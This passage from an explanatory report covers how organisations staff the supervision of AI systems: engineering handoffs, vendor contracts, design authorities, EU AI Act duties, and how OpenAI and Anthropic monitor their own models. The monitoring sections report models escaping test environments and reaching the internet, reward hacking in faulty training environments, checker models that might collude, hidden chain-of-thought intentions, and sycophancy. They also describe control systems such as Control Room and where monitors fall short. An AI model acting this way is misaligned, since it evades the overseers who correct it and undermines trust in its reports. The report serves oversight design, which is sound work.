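Google found that reviews of services already in use came rather late, so it began involving site reliability engineers (SREs) during design. The SREs then knew which compromises the developers had made because they had helped choose them. They could also help with a "dark launch", in which the new service receives a copy of real requests and Google discards its answers. An insurer could do the same by having the agent sort real claims for a month and using only the human claims handlers' decisions. Supervisors would see how the agent normally behaves before its mistakes could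 harm a customer.

In extreme cases, Google's SRE teams also have the right to hand responsibility for a service's on-call alerts back to its developers until the service meets the SRE team's standards. Google's 2016 book describes this as uncommon, because the two teams can usually fix the problem together. According to Ilmo's *My notes on the SRE book*, Google also limits operational work to 50% of SREs' time, so a team has a reason to object when a service needs constant attention. Knowing that they may have to handle the alerts again gives developers a reason to build a more reliable service.

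According to TechBeacon's *SRE in practice*, Google's developers also keep some contact with running services, for example by being on call during business hours. This keeps their knowledge current, so they can still give useful advice a year later.

Google acknowledged in *SRE Engagement Model*, a chapter of a later book, that the model is less effective when services are too numerous or complex. Some details may also have changed, since Google published a completely rewritten edition of *Site Reliability Engineering* a decade after the first. The greatest difference for most deployers is that Google's two teams share an employer, so an SRE can read and help rewrite code that a vendor's customer may be unable to read or change.

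### Amazon's rule

Amazon chose to avoid the handoff. Werner Vogels, its chief technology officer, wrote in a 2006 blog comment that Amazon had no separate operations department: "you build it; you run it." He admitted that this was "painful at times" but argued that it led developers to automate operations and put them in direct contact with customers. In an interview quoted in the AWS post *ACM Queue*, he said that giving developers operational duties had "greatly enhanced the quality of the services".

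Under Amazon's rule, the person who answers an alarm can often explain the design and repair it. The developers don't have to guess which facts another team will need. They also have a strong reason to improve a badly designed alarm, because it can wake them at night.

But those developers may never write down what they know, so the company can still face a handoff when they resign. They also have less time for new work, and people outside the team may not question their judgment. Knight Capital's staff had the same sort of access, and their attempt to fix the fault made it worse.

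Google's reviewers bring experience from other services and may notice a weakness that the developers have grown used to. Preparing for a review also forces the developers to explain their design while they still remember it. However, the company has to pay for a second group of skilled engineers and wait months for each takeover.

Both companies' accounts come from people who helped create or run these arrangements. Neither includes a controlled comparison, so they are better evidence of the reasoning behind the arrangements than of the results. The two companies' models are also more alike than the slogan suggests, because developers run many of Google's services without a dedicated SRE team.

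Amazon's rule suits an organisation that builds its own AI system and changes it every week, since a second team's knowledge would soon be out of date. Google's model is better for a fairly stable system that needs monitoring around the clock. An organisation that buys its system from a vendor cannot adopt Amazon's rule in full, but it can use its contract to require the people who built the product to answer serious alarms.

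### What outsourced software maintenance teaches

Companies have handed software over to other firms' engineers for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. These engineers must change the code as well as monitor it, so they probably need more design knowledge than most supervisors of AI systems.

Productivity can fall sharply after a handoff. Mockus (2009), in *Succession*, used code-change records to identify 1,012 pairs of developers in which one had taken over work from the other, then compared how many changes each made per month. When work moved offshore, it took about two new developers to match one original developer. The largest products needed about three times as many successors as the smallest.

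Successors also did worse when the departing developer had worked mainly on one product, or was handing over code that was not their main responsibility. Successors' relative productivity was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people who took over from the same developer, so with four successors, each was about half as productive as a single successor would have been. Mockus had expected transfers to improve as the organisation gained experience, but he found no clear sign that they did.

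Changes per month are a crude measure, because one careful repair may be worth more than five quick ones. Mockus also inferred most of the pairs from the code, after checking the method against ten relationships he had confirmed in interviews. Some of the pairs may therefore never have spoken to each other. His figures describe what happened after work changed hands, but they cannot show how much difference better teaching would have made.

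Leaving newcomers to work out the system alone also has drawbacks. *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss* (Rigby, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier research in which people who maintained abandoned code were less productive and more likely to make mistakes.

Krancher and Dibbern (2012), in *Learning Software Maintenance Tasks in Offshoring Projects*, looked more closely at the teaching by studying five engineers from Indian vendors who were taking over software at a large Swiss bank. They interviewed the engineers, experts and managers, observed training sessions and read project documents. They divided the five handoffs into 63 periods, each with a different combination of activities, and rated for each how mentally demanding the work was and how much the engineer learned.

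The engineers learned most from real maintenance tasks of moderate difficulty. These included making a requested change, working out how someone had solved an earlier problem, and watching an expert solve a new one. Studying documents or code for their own sake did not count as a real task, and neither did listening to presentations. When a task was too hard, the experts could make it manageable in several ways:

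- choose a simpler task that did not touch the most complex parts of the system
- do part of it themselves, for example by designing a change and leaving the newcomer to carry it out
- explain the background or point to the relevant documents

Documents and presentations therefore helped most when they supported a task the engineer was already trying to do. For a new AI supervisor, the task could be sorting ten old alarms into true and false, with the answers to the first five supplied.

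The evidence for real tasks is limited. About 94% of the periods included a real task, leaving very few without one for comparison. All the periods also came from the same five people. Krancher and Dibbern regarded the statistics as only indicative, although the interviews supported the same conclusion.

The study also shows why a willing expert may still teach badly. The bank's experts were busy, and a manager reported that some thought, "I am faster if I do it on my own." They were probably right on any given day. A deployer that wants builders to teach should ask their manager to relieve them of other work while they do it.

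Later work by the same researchers supports this emphasis on guided practice. In *Knowledge Transfer in Software Maintenance Outsourcing*, Krancher and Dibbern (2020) concluded from five transfers at a Swiss bank that knowledge of the particular software mattered most. In *Knowledge transfer in software-maintenance offshore outsourcing*, Krancher (2013) found from eight cases that the choice of tasks may matter more than how much information the experts share. He thought the client should direct the learning at first, because newcomers may not know how to direct it themselves or may not dare to, and then gradually step back.

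*Governing individual learning in the transition phase of software maintenance offshoring* reached a similar conclusion from four projects. Newcomers' control over their own learning was central, but a lack of trust or expertise could hinder this. *Managing Knowledge Transfer in Software-Maintenance Outsourcing Transitions* (2014) suggests remedies for a stalled transfer, including having experts and newcomers overlap for longer and choosing people with closely related experience.

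This evidence doesn't establish how long a newcomer takes to become fully competent. The records from the Swiss bank cover three to five months of each handoff, and Google's takeovers lasted six to nine months. A supervisor who will never edit code may need less time. Even so, a deployer who plans only two days of presentations is relying on the method with the least evidence behind it.

### Engineers placed with the customer

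After the handoff, a deployer can keep access to design knowledge by hosting some of the vendor's engineers. These forward-deployed engineers work closely with one customer, often at its offices, and fit the product to its data and routines. The data-analysis company Palantir made the role well known, and OpenAI and Anthropic built up similar teams in 2025 and 2026.

After several months at the insurer, such an engineer would understand the agent's software and also know that claims look different after a storm, two kinds of knowledge that a handoff usually separates. A supervisor could ask the engineer about an odd result without opening a support request.

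A builder may not know everything about the system. The engineer who connected a model to an insurer's records, for example, may not have helped train it. The insurer should ask what the engineer can find out from colleagues, and whether the engineer can reach the people who tested the model.

The arrangement can also stop the deployer's own staff from learning. Asking the engineer is quicker than diagnosing a fault, so the supervisors get little practice, and the engineer gradually becomes the real supervisor. When the contract ends, the engineer leaves with their knowledge of both the product and the customer. The deployer can reduce this risk by making teaching part of the engineer's job and by having its own staff lead the response to faults while the engineer watches.

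British nuclear regulation offers a test of whether a deployer can count an outsider's knowledge as its own. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a nuclear operator to keep enough expertise in-house to control safety at all times. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) lets the operator count some contractors as part of that expertise if they train and work under its arrangements. But the company that designed the plant always counts as outside help, even if it stays involved for the life of the plant. By that standard, a forward-deployed engineer is also outside help, even if they work full-time in the customer's office.

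### What to put in the vendor's contract

A support contract costs less than a resident engineer and can last longer. To be useful for supervision, it should cover more than repairs:

- access to someone who understands the design, at the hours when the system runs
- notice of changes to the model, its instructions or its safeguards, early enough for the deployer to test them
- prompt warning of serious faults that the vendor or its other customers discover
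- help with investigating incidents, including access to logs
- help with moving to another system when the contract ends

British health and safety law already places some of these duties on anyone who designs or supplies equipment for use at work. According to ONR's *Design Authority Capability* (2025), the supplier must take the steps needed to give users adequate information about what the equipment is designed for and how to use it safely, and must tell them if it later discovers a serious risk. A buyer of hosted AI should write the same duties into its contract, because a law about equipment may not cover hosted AI. EU law requires high-risk AI systems to come with instructions for use, which provide some of the same information.

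The original designer of an aircraft has a duty to help respond to safety problems throughout the aircraft's life, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. After a serious event, the aviation authority in the designer's country can order a remedy based on the designer's proposal, and authorities elsewhere make their airlines apply it. A fault that one airline discovers can therefore lead to repairs at all of them.

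Reactor vendors have no such continuing responsibility, so plants of the same model gradually become different, as World Nuclear News reported in *Nuclear plant design needs blue sky approach*. The same could happen to an AI product after 50 customers have each adjusted its instructions and thresholds. A warning based on a fault in one customer's version might then be useless or misleading to another. The vendor needs to know how each customer has configured the product, and the contract can require customers to report this.

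Medicine has not yet settled how to divide these duties. In November 2026 the American Medical Association proposed separate responsibilities for doctors, AI developers and healthcare organisations, as Vaidya reported in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (2026). Buyers may also underestimate the cost of the work after launch. The Mayo Clinic's chief AI officer said that maintaining clinical AI was costing far more than expected, according to Diaz in *Mayo AI chief* (2026).

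A deployer with a support contract may still not know what to ask. Naur's second compiler team learned of its worst mistakes only by sending its plans to the original programmers, and a deployer can likewise have the vendor review any important change before it goes live. The deployer should also call the support line on a Sunday before the handoff is complete, because the "24-hour support" promised in a contract may come from someone who has only read the same manual as the customer.

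### A design authority inside the deployer

A design authority is a named body inside the operating organisation that keeps the design knowledge and must approve changes. The idea is well established in nuclear power, where a plant may run for longer than anyone's career. In 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published *Maintaining the Design Integrity of Nuclear Installations Throughout Their Operating Life*, known as INSAG-19, on behalf of an expert advisory group. INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, lists duties from the report, including controlling the design records, managing contact with designers, and preserving and expanding the knowledge base.

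ONR's guidance on design authorities lists criteria that inspectors can use to apply this idea. The design authority should be independent of the people who run the plant and have a clear line to the board. It approves or rejects design changes, and it can recommend changing or suspending operations. It must know why the design is as it is, what its designers assumed, how they tested it, and what experience has since revealed. ONR also expects it to be able to reproduce the design calculations if necessary, usually with the original designer's help.

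No deployer could meet that last requirement for a large AI model, because deployers cannot repeat the training. But a deployer can keep a record of each version it has used, the instructions and thresholds it chose, the reasons for them, and the tests and incidents that followed. At the insurer, the design authority might be three people who spend a few hours a week on the agent: a senior claims handler, an engineer and someone from the risk department. Raising the payment limit would need their approval. So would a new agreement with a broker, because brokers' summaries may confuse the agent.

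The World Nuclear Association's *Implementation of the Design Authority Within a Nuclear Operating Organization* (2017) recommends mixing engineers from several fields with operating, safety and licensing staff, because a change to the plant may also require changes to its procedures. Similarly, an engineer at the insurer might see no danger in shortening a queue that the claims handlers rely on to catch duplicate payments.

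ONR allows the design authority to rely on outside designers for specialised knowledge, provided that the operator remains an "intelligent customer", able to recognise when it needs outside work, specify that work, supervise it and judge the result. If contractors prepare a safety analysis, the operator's staff must understand its limits and be able to challenge its data and assumptions, but they need not be able to carry out the analysis themselves. Similarly, the insurer's staff need to notice if the vendor's accuracy test contained no claims from brokers, but they do not need to know how to train a language model.

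Small organisations may struggle to do even this much. The World Nuclear Association's *Design Knowledge and Design Change Management in the Operation of Nuclear Fleets* warns that the requirement can be hard for new or small operators to meet, especially when they buy a plant ready to run. It recommends that operators of similar plants share their experience, as some already do through owners' groups. Small insurers that use the same AI agent could likewise pool their incident reports and agree on what to ask the vendor.

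If only one member of a design authority understands the system and that person leaves, the others may go on approving changes they cannot assess. ONR therefore expects succession plans for people whose knowledge nobody else has, and arrangements to record their informal knowledge.

People can also bypass the design authority. ONR does not want outside designers to settle matters directly with plant operators. A well-meaning forward-deployed engineer could easily do this by adjusting an agent's instructions after a user complains over lunch. The deployer should welcome the suggestion but send it to the design authority before anyone applies it.

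| Arrangement | Main cost | Typical failure | A sensible precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's engineers placed with the customer | Fees for skilled staff, whom vendors may reserve for large customers | The deployer's staff stop learning, and the knowledge leaves with the engineer | Have the deployer's own staff lead the response to faults |
| Support contract | Regular fees, and time spent testing changes and chasing answers | The vendor meets the terms but supplies nobody who understands the design | Try the support line with a difficult question before accepting the system |
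| Design authority inside the deployer | Permanent staff time and slower changes | It approves changes that its members no longer understand | Train a successor for each member and ask for written reasons for decisions |

These arrangements work best in combination. Only the design authority belongs to the deployer, so it is the most likely to survive a dispute with the vendor. But the vendor often keeps the detailed knowledge of the reasons for the design, so without a good contract the design authority may have nobody to ask. A small deployer of a low-risk tool could manage with a contract and one well-informed employee who has a deputy. Placing engineers with the customer makes most sense during the handoff and the first months afterwards, when the supervisors have the most questions.

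### When the vendor changes or withdraws the model

An update can undo part of a successful handoff. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI later said that its formal tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Builders can miss such a change before release, so a customer's supervisors also need time to look for it.

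Deployers should treat an important update as a small handoff. They can run the old and new versions on the same saved cases and ask experienced supervisors to examine the differences, including those that don't change the overall score. The vendor should explain what it changed and again supervise the system alongside the deployer's staff for the first few days. Staff also have to revise the runbooks, since an instruction that worked around a fault in the old version may cause problems in the new one.

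Some vendors let customers choose a fixed version of a model, which gives customers time to prepare for updates. But if a customer stays on an old version for too long, the vendor's engineers gradually forget how it worked and may stop supporting it.

A model may be withdrawn without useful notice, as when Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 after a government order. The deployer then needs another model that it has already tested, or people who can do the work by hand. The insurer's agent normally sends 50% to 60% of claims to immediate payment, so without it people would have to handle 2 to 2.5 times as many claims. Many of the extra claims would be simple, but the insurer should still work out in advance how many days its staff could cope and which claims they would handle first.

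If the vendor goes out of business, the deployer can lose the service and the people who understood it at the same time. ONR expects nuclear operators to plan for the insolvency, merger or takeover of the companies that designed their plants. The loss of expertise may be harder to notice after a takeover than after a bankruptcy, because the new owner can keep providing support after the engineers who knew the product have left. The deployer should therefore ask which of those engineers are staying.

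Some customers arrange escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the vendor's code and releases it if the vendor fails. This helps much less if the product depends on a model that another company hosts, because the code will not run without that model. A product built on published weights is safer, since the deployer can keep its own copy of the model. Even with all the files, the insurer would be like the later programmers who inherited Naur's compiler without its authors. The contract could let the insurer hire some of the vendor's engineers for a few months after the vendor fails, and the insurer should use that time to train its own staff or move its claims to another system.

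## How AI developers staff monitoring of their own models

Large AI developers monitor both how customers use their models and what the models do inside the company. Customer monitoring covers misuse by people and misbehaviour by models working for them. Internal monitoring covers models during training and tests, and while they work as agents for the company's own employees. A customer who calls a vendor about a fault will be dealing with a company that divides these jobs among several teams.

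OpenAI and Anthropic described their monitoring in 2026, after models from each company broke into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the companies, and it shows more about what staff are supposed to do than about how well they do it.

### Watching customers

Software makes the first check. Anthropic releases its models with classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. They examine requests and answers in real time and block prohibited activity such as writing malware, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Organisations that test unreleased models often work with weaker safeguards. Anthropic now asks them to run their own live monitor, which must alert a person and end the test if the model goes beyond what the testers agreed.

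Anthropic employees also learn about odd model behaviour from the public. In an April 2026 risk update, Anthropic said these reports reach them through channels including emails, social media posts and the thumbs-down button in its app.

OpenAI also investigates incidents after they happen, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, 2026). AI agents and human reviewers look for customers involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons or distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers), and for cases where the model itself misbehaved. They can combine information from several accounts, whereas a filter that sees one request at a time may find nothing wrong with any single request.

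Neither company appears to publish how many people review customers' activity, or how many of them are contractors.

Somebody also has to check that the filters are running. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. ai.rud.is (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. A reviewer who waits for alerts has no reason to worry when none arrive, so a developer needs a person or program to regularly send the filter something it should block.

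### Who answers an alert at OpenAI

OpenAI expanded its internal monitoring after July 2026, when one of its research models got out of a closed test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Until then OpenAI had concentrated on the work it thought riskiest and had not monitored every training run or test in which a model used tools.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an expanded system with four automated layers before any person is involved. Simple detectors read the model's activations as it produces each piece of text. Anything suspicious goes to a second model for review, then to an AI agent that investigates, and then to a longer automated investigation.

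OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI did not say how many people are on call, or who decides if the three teams disagree.

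OpenAI's safety monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its total computing it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so outsiders cannot work out how much computing power the monitoring uses in total.

OpenAI built a central system called Control Room that tracks the jobs running models across its research computers and can stop them. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains the mechanism. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to stop. The next time that job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it does not. If Control Room fails, the software rejects every request until Control Room is working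 again. A monitor can also pause a job without waiting for a person if the risk seems high enough.

Control Room halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. That figure excludes the time taken to detect a problem and decide to act. On 20 September 2026, a research model gained limited access to the internet during training. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to look into it three minutes later, and staff stopped the job about two and a half hours after that, 日本時事新聞 reported. If this was a highest-priority alert, staff took far longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had announced in August.

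So the delay came from people deciding what the alert meant, as it had at Tyler Capital. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated. By November it had automated this particular decision. If a monitor detects that a model in training has reached the internet, software stops the job and pages security staff.

### Reviews between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. "Alignment" in the table means training a model to behave as its developers intend.

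| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and experiments in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring | Security staff respond when a model reaches the internet |
| Internal deployment | Employees' ordinary work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Employees decide what to do when an automatic reviewer sends back a risky coding action |
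| External deployment | Use by the public and other organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigations afterwards | Outside testers examine the most capable models before release; reviewers investigate accounts later |

At each review, some supervision of the model passes to other people in the same company. During research, the people closest to the model helped train it. Once it is deployed internally, an employee in another department who doesn't know how the model behaved in training may have to judge whether the agent should delete a file or send a message. When a model is released publicly, the team that can stop it may also change, because OpenAI withdraws models from customers through arrangements separate from Control Room.

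More senior people decide on safeguards and releases. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Any employee can propose publishing an incident, and the advisory group settles disputes about whether to publish it. In September, OpenAI released six accounts of unexpected or concerning behaviour with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

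### Who reads the flags at Anthropic

Anthropic's April 2026 update gives one of the few published figures for human review. AI models examine records of how the company's own staff use its agents, and filters discard common false alarms. Researchers then read about 50 trajectories a week, each a record of what an agent did during a task. These researchers specialise in AI control, the study of how to prevent harm from a model that might not be trustworthy.

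A small team could review fifty flags a week, or ten each working day. But that number measures how many flags reach the researchers and is a poor guide to how much goes wrong. One of the filters removes 95% of the flags it receives, so whoever adjusts it strongly affects what the researchers see. Anthropic acknowledged that it regularly updated these filters without measuring how the updates affected the number of real problems that reached a person.

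When someone at Anthropic finds strange behaviour in a model, they report it on the company's internal Slack. Staff then decide how much effort to spend investigating it. They are more likely to set up a well-staffed team for a major problem, and less likely to investigate a rare failure with no obvious route to serious harm. Anthropic had not evaluated how well these investigations detect a misaligned model or find a remedy.

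Anthropic also relies on informal supervision by employees whose job is not monitoring. They use its models for tasks that take hours or days, and they have a reason to check the work because they know the usual mistakes, such as insecure code and exaggerated research results. This supervision depends on their having time to check.

At Anthropic, human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of an automated monitor's warnings about faulty training environments. These practice environments set a model a task and reward success, and by spring 2026 the company was producing them faster than staff could vet them. When the monitor flagged one, a person had to decide whether it was faulty. Wrongly dismissing a flag kept a faulty environment in use for longer, and a model could learn from it that cheating is rewarded.

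In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. It is now tightening the rules for dismissing a flag. The freeze gave reviewers time to catch up. Hiring alone might not have done so, because new reviewers would have had to learn to recognise a faulty environment while the backlog kept growing.

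Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work during 2026 and paused most new product features. That figure doesn't measure how many people monitor its models. By early summer, most of the teams had met their targets and could return to their earlier work. Even then, Anthropic said, the effort had overlooked tests of its models, especially those run by outside partners. After the July incidents, it added a classifier to its own tests that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic did not specify the roles of the people who answer these alerts or can halt a training run.

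Some jobs are too large for human reviewers. Anthropic says it searched 481 million transcripts and had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed more than 150,000 hours.

When one Claude model checks another, both may share a weakness, or the checker may cover for the other. Anthropic thought such collusion unlikely for Mythos Preview, an earlier model. Its researchers had spent tens of hours reading transcripts, many chosen without relying on a model's scores, and found few important problems that the checker had missed. That was a sensible check, although it covered only a tiny part of the record.

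### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

METR, an independent research organisation that tests AI models, has examined this work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A METR staff member also spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and found several new ones, some of which Anthropic fixed.

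In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

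Anthropic let METR read examples that it had left out of the public version. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Customers, who have only the public version, would probably have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring.

METR described its review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Still, METR was judging Anthropic's own account of the monitoring, much as compliance staff in some trading firms depend on what programmers tell them. METR expects future reviews to have different terms.

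### Are these companies builder-run?

Like Tyler Capital, an AI developer runs and monitors the system it built, at least when the model is used inside the company. But Tyler Capital is small enough that anyone who saw an odd order could ask the engineers. At a large developer, the researcher who reads a flagged transcript may never have worked on training the model that produced it.

Monitors who work at the same company as a model's builders still have options that a customer lacks. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Staff traced the habit to training environments that did mention one. They discarded three days of training, changed the environments, and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. A customer might have seen the notes, but could not have traced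 them to their source or undone the training.

The people who train a model can also make it harder to monitor. Many monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. A model is easier to catch if it writes down its intention to cheat. Developers call this quality monitorability, and OpenAI tests for it during training and before release. If training rewards or punishes what a model writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to hide its intentions. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on the reasoning in a fraction of its runs, and traced this to several configuration errors. A team that makes such an error might see no harm in its own results, even though the monitoring team has lost part of its evidence.

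Monitors need a say in how their colleagues train the model, as well as access to its output. OpenAI wants monitorability to be the first safety check that all leading developers share, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal does not specify how a developer would pass the check.

Whether the monitors are independent is less clear. EU trading rules require a monitor who can challenge the trader and does not report to them. OpenAI pages the research team, which knows the training run best but also loses time if the run stops. It also pages the safety and security teams, which is a reasonable compromise. But OpenAI did not say in its August statement who these teams report to, or whether either can order a pause that the researchers oppose. Above them, the leaders who can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice are also responsible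 for the company's products and revenue.

AI developers supervise the models they build, but within each company the builder's knowledge and authority are spread over several groups. This works if the groups can reach one another quickly and a monitor can stop a run without first having to persuade others.

### When safety staff object or leave

An independent check also depends on employees who are willing to object and who know what they may tell an outside reviewer such as METR. A developer can help by writing down in advance what staff may share, with whom, and whom to ask when they are unsure. It should also let someone outside the employee's management chain hear a dispute before it becomes a disciplinary matter.

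The people who write a developer's safety documents can be hard to replace. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, that developers should produce structured safety documents before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward). The writers of such documents need to know which tests the company dropped, which results surprised people, and which wording was disputed. A successor will find little of this in the finished reports. Customers who rely on a developer's safety reports could compare the first one written under a new lead with the last one under the old lead, and ask about any test that has disappeared.

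### What the developer stops seeing after release

Everything so far assumes that the developer has records to examine. Many customers, such as hospitals and banks, have good reasons not to let a vendor keep their data. Some contracts therefore forbid the developer to retain requests and answers after processing them. Others use the model through a cloud company, or run it themselves. What the developer's staff can see depends on the contract, but the usual differences are these:

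| How the customer runs the model | What the developer's staff can see | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's servers, with records kept for a time | Requests, answers and alerts | Anything older than the agreed period, and what the customer does with the answers |
| On the developer's servers, with no retention | Results of automatic checks made while the model answers | The text itself, when a fault or a pattern of misuse comes to light later |
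| In a cloud that the customer or a cloud company controls | Whatever the contract requires others to send back | A direct view of requests, and often the means to connect related accounts |
| From published weights | Public reports, and tests on the developer's own copy | All requests, and any knowledge of how people have altered their copies |

No-retention terms harm later investigations most. A real-time classifier can still block a request, but a reviewer can't reread the conversation to check whether the classifier was right, and staff can't search old records when they learn of a new kind of failure. Anthropic found one unauthorised intrusion about seven months after it happened, and only because it still had the transcripts. The company would probably never have known about the intrusion if it had deleted them after a month.

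Developers have to weigh monitoring against their customers' privacy. Concern about cyberattacks influenced a data retention decision in Anthropic's August report, according to ai.rud.is. A developer could keep more data from its most capable models than from its others, but customers with strict legal duties might then be unable to use those models.

When a model runs in a customer's own cloud, staff at the developer might get no alerts. The 30-minute rule, the researchers who read 50 trajectories a week and the 35-second stop are all part of the developer's own research or internal use. A deployer should not assume that they cover its agents, and should ask the vendor which monitors will run on the deployer's account, whether a person reads the flags, and at what hours that person can stop the model.

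A deployer can make up for part of what the developer cannot see by keeping its own records. The home insurer with the claims agent, which has no-retention terms with its vendor, might store a year of the agent's decisions on its own computers. If its supervisor noticed the agent accepting old repair bills, the insurer could remove the customers' names from a dozen examples and send them to the vendor's engineers to investigate. The insurer could also search the rest of the year's records for payments it should not have made.

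## How deployers staff supervision

A deployer that can't rely on the developer's monitors needs supervisors of its own. The EU's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act sets out what those supervisors need. The Act calls the builder of a system its "provider". The Act's main rules on supervision cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that sifts job applications and AI that performs a safety function in a regulated product.

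Human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", according to European Commission guidelines quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). An employer therefore can't avoid the duties for high-risk systems by having a manager approve every ranking the software produces.

### What the law requires

The builder has to supply instructions with a high-risk system. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, requires them to include the system's purpose, its accuracy in tests, anything known to affect that accuracy, foreseeable risks, and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. The instructions would be the place to mention, for example, the blood count that Epic's sepsis model needs.

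Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's edition, the builder must also design the system so that supervisors can:

- understand its abilities and limits well enough to notice unexpected behaviour
- stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret what it produces
- ignore, override or reverse an output
- stop it safely

The builder can include these measures in the product or specify some for the deployer to carry out. The Act sets a minimum number of supervisors only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two qualified people must each confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work.

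*Article 26*, in the European Commission's edition, lists the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that normal use may endanger people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend the system and promptly tell the authorities and the builder or distributor. After a serious incident, it must immediately contact the builder, before anyone else.

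These duties affect the staffing rota. A hospital would struggle to meet them if its only weekend supervisor could report a fault but not suspend the model. The deployer can otherwise organise its staff as it likes.

### What changed in 2026

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them, partly because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were not ready. The independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* compares the old and new dates.

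| Duty | Who must meet it | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Builders and deployers of any AI system | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, but the duty is weaker |
| Articles 13, 14 and 26, for high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment | Builders for 13 and 14; deployers for 26 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13, 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products | Builders for 13 and 14; deployers for 26 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

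Some systems may never come under the high-risk rules. The full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts a system that is already in use on the relevant date, unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could keep using an old recruitment tool for years without any duty under Article 26 to train the people who supervise it.

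AI literacy means the skills and knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required builders and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough of it. Both now have to "take measures to support" it, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. EU lawmakers thought the stricter duty was unsuitable for some organisations and a burden on small ones. A deployer can now comply by running a sensible course, even if some attendees still can't recognise a fault.

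The invented home insurer from earlier sections would probably have only this weaker duty. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but does not mention household claims. The insurer would still have good reason to follow Article 26 voluntarily, since an agent that pays 40 claims twice costs it the same amount whether or not the law classes the agent as high-risk.

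### What the law leaves out

Article 13 requires builders to disclose known limits but not the reasons for the design or a history of past failures. A builder could leave out a near miss if it believes it has fixed the cause. The builder must give its contact details, but none of these articles entitles a supervisor to speak to someone who understands the design.

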